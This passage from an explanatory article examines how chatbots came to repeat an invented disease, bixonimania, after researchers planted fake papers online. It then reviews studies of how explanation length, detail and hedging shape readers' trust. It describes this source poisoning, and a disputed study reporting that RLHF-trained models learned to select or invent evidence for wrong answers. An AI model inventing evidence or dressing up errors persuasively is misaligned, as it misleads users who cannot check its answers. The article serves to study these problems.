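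It is less clear where Gemini and ChatGPT got their answers. They may have searched the internet, or they may have taken the connection to blue light from the user's question. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both Common Crawl and chatbots' live internet access but doesn't say which led to which answer, and the Star doesn't distinguish between them either.

Training became a more plausible source over time. By 2025, the posts and papers had been online long enough for developers to include them in a new model's training text, and the *Cureus* article had added to them. An answer from that year could have come from search, training or both.

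Researchers could test this by turning search off and asking about bixonimania without mentioning screens or light. A model that still gave 1 in 90,000 would almost certainly have learned the figure in training. If the model instead declined to answer, or guessed from the ending "-mania" that the disease was psychiatric, the original answer probably came from search.

An assistant that searches can stop repeating a false claim sooner than one that relies only on its training. After a server withdraws a paper, a search may return the withdrawal notice instead of the paper. Unless a search turns up a correction, a model that learned the false claim in training may keep repeating it until its developer retrains or replaces the model.

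### Why one case can't give a rate

The bixonimania experiment shows that a few planted documents can lead several chatbots to describe an invented disease as real, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Osmanovic Thunström designed the documents to look credible to an AI system, and a similar experiment that failed would probably never have made the news. Neither her interview nor the reports in The Star and Smithsonian magazine give the number of prompts or the share of answers that mentioned bixonimania.

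Even if bixonimania had been chosen at random from many invented diseases, one success in one attempt would be compatible with any success rate from 2.5% to 100% (95% confidence interval). To estimate the rate, researchers would need dozens of invented diseases, with one document about some and five or ten about others, and would have to ask each chatbot the same questions many times.

Doing that on the open web would spread dozens of false diseases, and Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients about limiting the harm from just one. A private document collection would be safer, but it wouldn't show how a commercial search engine ranks a new page.

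### What a citation can confirm

Chatbots that search often put links beside their claims. A reader can use a link to check whether the source exists and supports the claim, but the source may still be wrong. For example, someone who followed a link from "1 in 90,000" to the first fake paper would have found that figure in the abstract.

If a program measured factual precision against the retrieved pages, an answer that faithfully repeated the fake papers would score 100%. The score would measure how well the model followed its sources, so someone would still have to check whether the sources were right.

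Several citations can also trace back to one origin. By the end of 2024, a search for bixonimania could have returned the blog posts, two preprints and a peer-reviewed journal article, all of which led back to Osmanovic Thunström's team. She believes the journal article made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the chatbots' answers before and after the article appeared.

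For an unfamiliar disease, it is therefore worth reading past the cited paper's abstract and then looking for an account that doesn't depend on that paper, such as an expert-written entry in Orphanet. A missing entry is a good reason to ask a specialist before acting on the answer, but it doesn't prove that the disease is invented, because a newly described one may not be listed yet.

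## How readers judge long and fluent answers

A reader who can't check an answer against an independent source has to judge it by the answer alone. People often have to judge what others tell them in this way, and psychologists have studied two of the cues they use: how easy a statement is to read and how much detail it contains.

### Ease of reading

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the easy-to-read statements to be true more often than chance, and the harder ones at a rate no different from chance.

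The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process will probably make people more likely to believe it. Good grammar and clear headings should have this effect too, but the experiment varied only colour, so it is indirect evidence about how readers judge a chatbot's prose.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and it has a larger effect on belief, about 0.49 standard deviations. Trusting what is easy to process can be sensible, because if people hear a true statement more often than any particular false one, a familiar statement is more likely to be true. But a description of a rare disease can feel familiar because the reader has seen the same phrases in descriptions of other diseases. Those phrases make the answer easy to read whether or not it names the right gene or drug.

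### Minor details in court

Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes experiments that he and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. In one, students read a summary of a trial in which two witnesses disagreed about whether the defendant was the culprit. In some versions of the summary, the defence witness said that the culprit had dropped "a few store items", and in others, "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi".

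When the prosecution witness said she couldn't remember the snacks, 47% of students gave a guilty verdict after the vague version and only 6% after the detailed one. The detail made no significant difference when nobody asked her about the snacks. The students apparently took the detail as a sign of good memory, since they also thought the witness who gave it remembered the culprit's face better.

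If a family doctor says she would have to look up a rare disorder, and a chatbot immediately names a gene, an enzyme and a dose, the chatbot may seem to its user to have the better memory.

However, Bell reports that in four later studies, minor details had no significant effect on how honest people seemed. Detail can mislead in human testimony too. Wells and Leippe found in 1981 that people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details, possibly because they had been looking at the culprit's face.

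### When detail is good evidence

Detail is evidence of knowledge only if well-informed sources give it more often than badly informed ones. Suppose a witness who saw an event clearly has an 80% chance of giving a specific detail, and a witness who didn't has a 20% chance. If both kinds of witness are equally common, a witness who gives the detail has an 80% chance of having seen the event clearly.

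People who don't know a detail have good reasons to leave it out, because inventing one takes effort and a lawyer or another witness may expose it. Geoffrey Loftus (2010), in *What can a perception–memory expert tell a jury?*, points out that high confidence usually goes with high accuracy in everyday life, so it isn't surprising that confident witnesses sway jurors, even though some situations are known to produce false confidence.

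These reasons mostly don't apply to a language model. It can generate a wrong gene name as easily as a right one, and GPT-5 made almost as many claims about obscure cars as about famous ones. Suppose a model gives a specific detail 95% of the time on subjects it has learned well and 90% of the time on subjects it has barely learned. If both kinds of subject are equally common, the chance that the model has learned the subject well is 50% before a reader sees the detail and only 51% after.

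### Readers' confidence and the model's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Their 301 participants were native English speakers living in the United States. Some judged answers that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 gave to multiple-choice questions, and others judged GPT-4o mini's answers to trivia questions.

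Each participant saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Participants didn't see the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took this confidence from the probability of the chosen letter, and for trivia questions, they took it from the model's true-or-false check of its own answer.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style. The table shows discrimination as AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

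| Model | From the model's confidence | From readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. Readers' calibration was also much worse than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the answers' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

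Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who was used to chatbots being right more often would guess too high. That can't explain the poor discrimination, though, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates.

Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They evidently knew too little about these subjects to correct the model.

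### Longer explanations of the same answer

In the second experiment, 179 other participants saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and contained only the answer and a statement of confidence. Each length came in three versions, which began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

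Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short explanations, and least confident in those with none. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

This experiment isolates the effect of length on belief, because the model's answer stayed the same however long its explanation was. In ordinary use, length can be related to accuracy, though often only weakly, and replies that are longer than a question requires tend to be less accurate.

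The wording also strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when the explanation began "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Readers understood the hedges, but in this experiment the hedges were unrelated to the model's actual confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if an answer's wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses in which a reader happened to have seen cautious wording on a low-confidence answer, moderate wording on a medium-confidence one, or confident wording on a high-confidence one. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination were both better than in the first experiment for all three models.

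No participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so this result comes from a simulation. People might learn to trust reliable hedges more over time, or they might stop noticing them. The matched wording didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find the right one, and these participants couldn't look anything up.

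Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its probabilities warrant. People tend to prefer detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may teach models to write convincing ones. Alternatively, a model that has already given an answer may continue with text that makes the answer seem likely. In the second case, even a model with no preference training would tend to write explanations that support its wrong answers.

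### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people adopted a model's answer as their own. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half were wrong.

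Some answers were a single sentence, while others came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

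Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, it also made people more confident in their own answer, whether they followed Theta's answer or rejected it. Their average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants often agreed with wrong answers, even those given without an explanation, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose counterintuitive questions. They used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more plausible than the right one, which won't be true of most questions people ask a chatbot.

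Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement by 6 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10 points when Theta was wrong. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Most people who clicked still gave Theta's answer when it was wrong, but the group was right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

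The links were also unusually good. All the sources were real and relevant, and they were generally accurate. A link to one of the fake bixonimania papers would have made a false answer look better supported.

Contradictions within an explanation also helped some readers spot wrong answers. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that the country had more than two-thirds of the continent's people, but the populations it listed were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

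Whether an explanation helps readers overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the agreement rates in the table held for any model. If a model were right 90% of the time, as it might be on a well-covered subject, adding its explanation to the sources would raise the share of questions readers get right from 69% to 74%. If it were right only 20% of the time, as it might be on a very obscure subject, adding the explanation would lower that share from 40% to 34%.

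Longer conversations with a language model may make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions while talking with ChatGPT, then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation. They gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. The study was too small to measure the effect precisely.

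### Catching errors at different lengths

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, presented at a workshop in March 2026, Friedman, Wang and colleagues compared how well people catch errors in answers of different lengths. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 responses to questions from a critical-thinking test. A typical question was whether an argument depends on a particular assumption.

Eight of the responses were right. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning before it. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

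| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |
| Right | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) |

Participants judged medium-length responses most accurately, whether the response was correct or incorrect. The difference was small for correct responses. For incorrect ones, participants caught the error about half the time at medium length, but much less often when the response was short or long.

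Participants often seem to have just accepted what they read. They judged about three-quarters of the short responses correct, whether those responses were right or wrong. For long responses, they accepted about 69% of the wrong ones and 80% of the right ones. The gap was large only for medium-length responses, where they accepted 46% of the wrong ones and 81% of the right ones.

These results aren't enough evidence to recommend a particular length. The seven wrong responses were split into three groups, so each estimate rests on two or three questions, and the intervals overlap. The researchers didn't set the lengths in advance or write the same response at several lengths, so errors in the medium group may have been easier to spot for reasons other than length. The "long" responses were also shorter than many chatbot answers.

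The errors were also unusual because every wrong response contradicted its own reasoning, and some participants noticed that the conclusion switched at the end. A wrong gene in an otherwise accurate description of a disease creates no such contradiction, so a reader without medical knowledge would probably find it harder to catch.

### Whether post-training makes errors more convincing

If people often approve convincing mistakes, training a model to win their approval could make its mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training that uses a reward model based on human judgments. Other researchers have since challenged the result.

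Wen and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write computer programs. For the questions, 35 people saw the passage, the model's choice between two answers and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people far longer than three minutes to read, so the participants probably relied heavily on the argument. Ten students had ten minutes to test each program.

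After the training, people approved the models' output more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one based on general chatbot preferences. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18 percentage points. According to Wen and colleagues, the question-answering model had learned to select or invent evidence for its wrong answers.

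Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs. These made the training unrealistic and let a model very easily earn a high reward without doing the task well. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim.

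People in the original study accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, so the results still suggest that some ways of presenting a mistake are more convincing than others. But they are no longer good evidence that ordinary post-training teaches models to present mistakes in those ways. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one experiment, so their result doesn't rule out that possibility. Their criticism doesn't affect the findings of Steyvers or Kim, who studied how people respond to answers from existing chatbots.

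### Which models and readers these experiments cover

The newest model in these experiments is the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and most of the others date from 2024 or earlier. Current models make fewer mistakes on common subjects, which could make readers less alert to the mistakes that remain. But the experiments mainly measure how people respond to text, which probably changes more slowly than the models do. The effects of explanations and length may therefore persist after the accuracy figures for particular models are out of date.

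The readers were mostly adults in the United States judging subjects they knew little about. They had little to lose if they were wrong, and in the larger experiments they couldn't search for the answer themselves. Someone choosing a treatment has more reason to check and may be able to ask a doctor. In Kim and colleagues' small study, where a researcher was watching, people opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. So the online figures may overstate how readily people accept an answer that matters to them.

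None of these experiments tested how patients judge medical advice, though Kim and colleagues' studies included a few questions about health or the human body, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain more water. A patient who has lived with a rare disease for years may immediately notice a wrong symptom in an answer, but a newly diagnosed patient has much less knowledge to check it against and may also be more anxious for a clear and complete explanation.

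The answers were also short, with explanations of at most about 180 words in Kim and colleagues' main experiment, and each question had one right answer. A description of a disease, by contrast, might contain 30 claims, 25 true and five false. A reader who recognises several of the true claims could reasonably become more confident in the rest, including the false ones. None of the experiments measured this effect, because they asked people to judge one answer as a whole.
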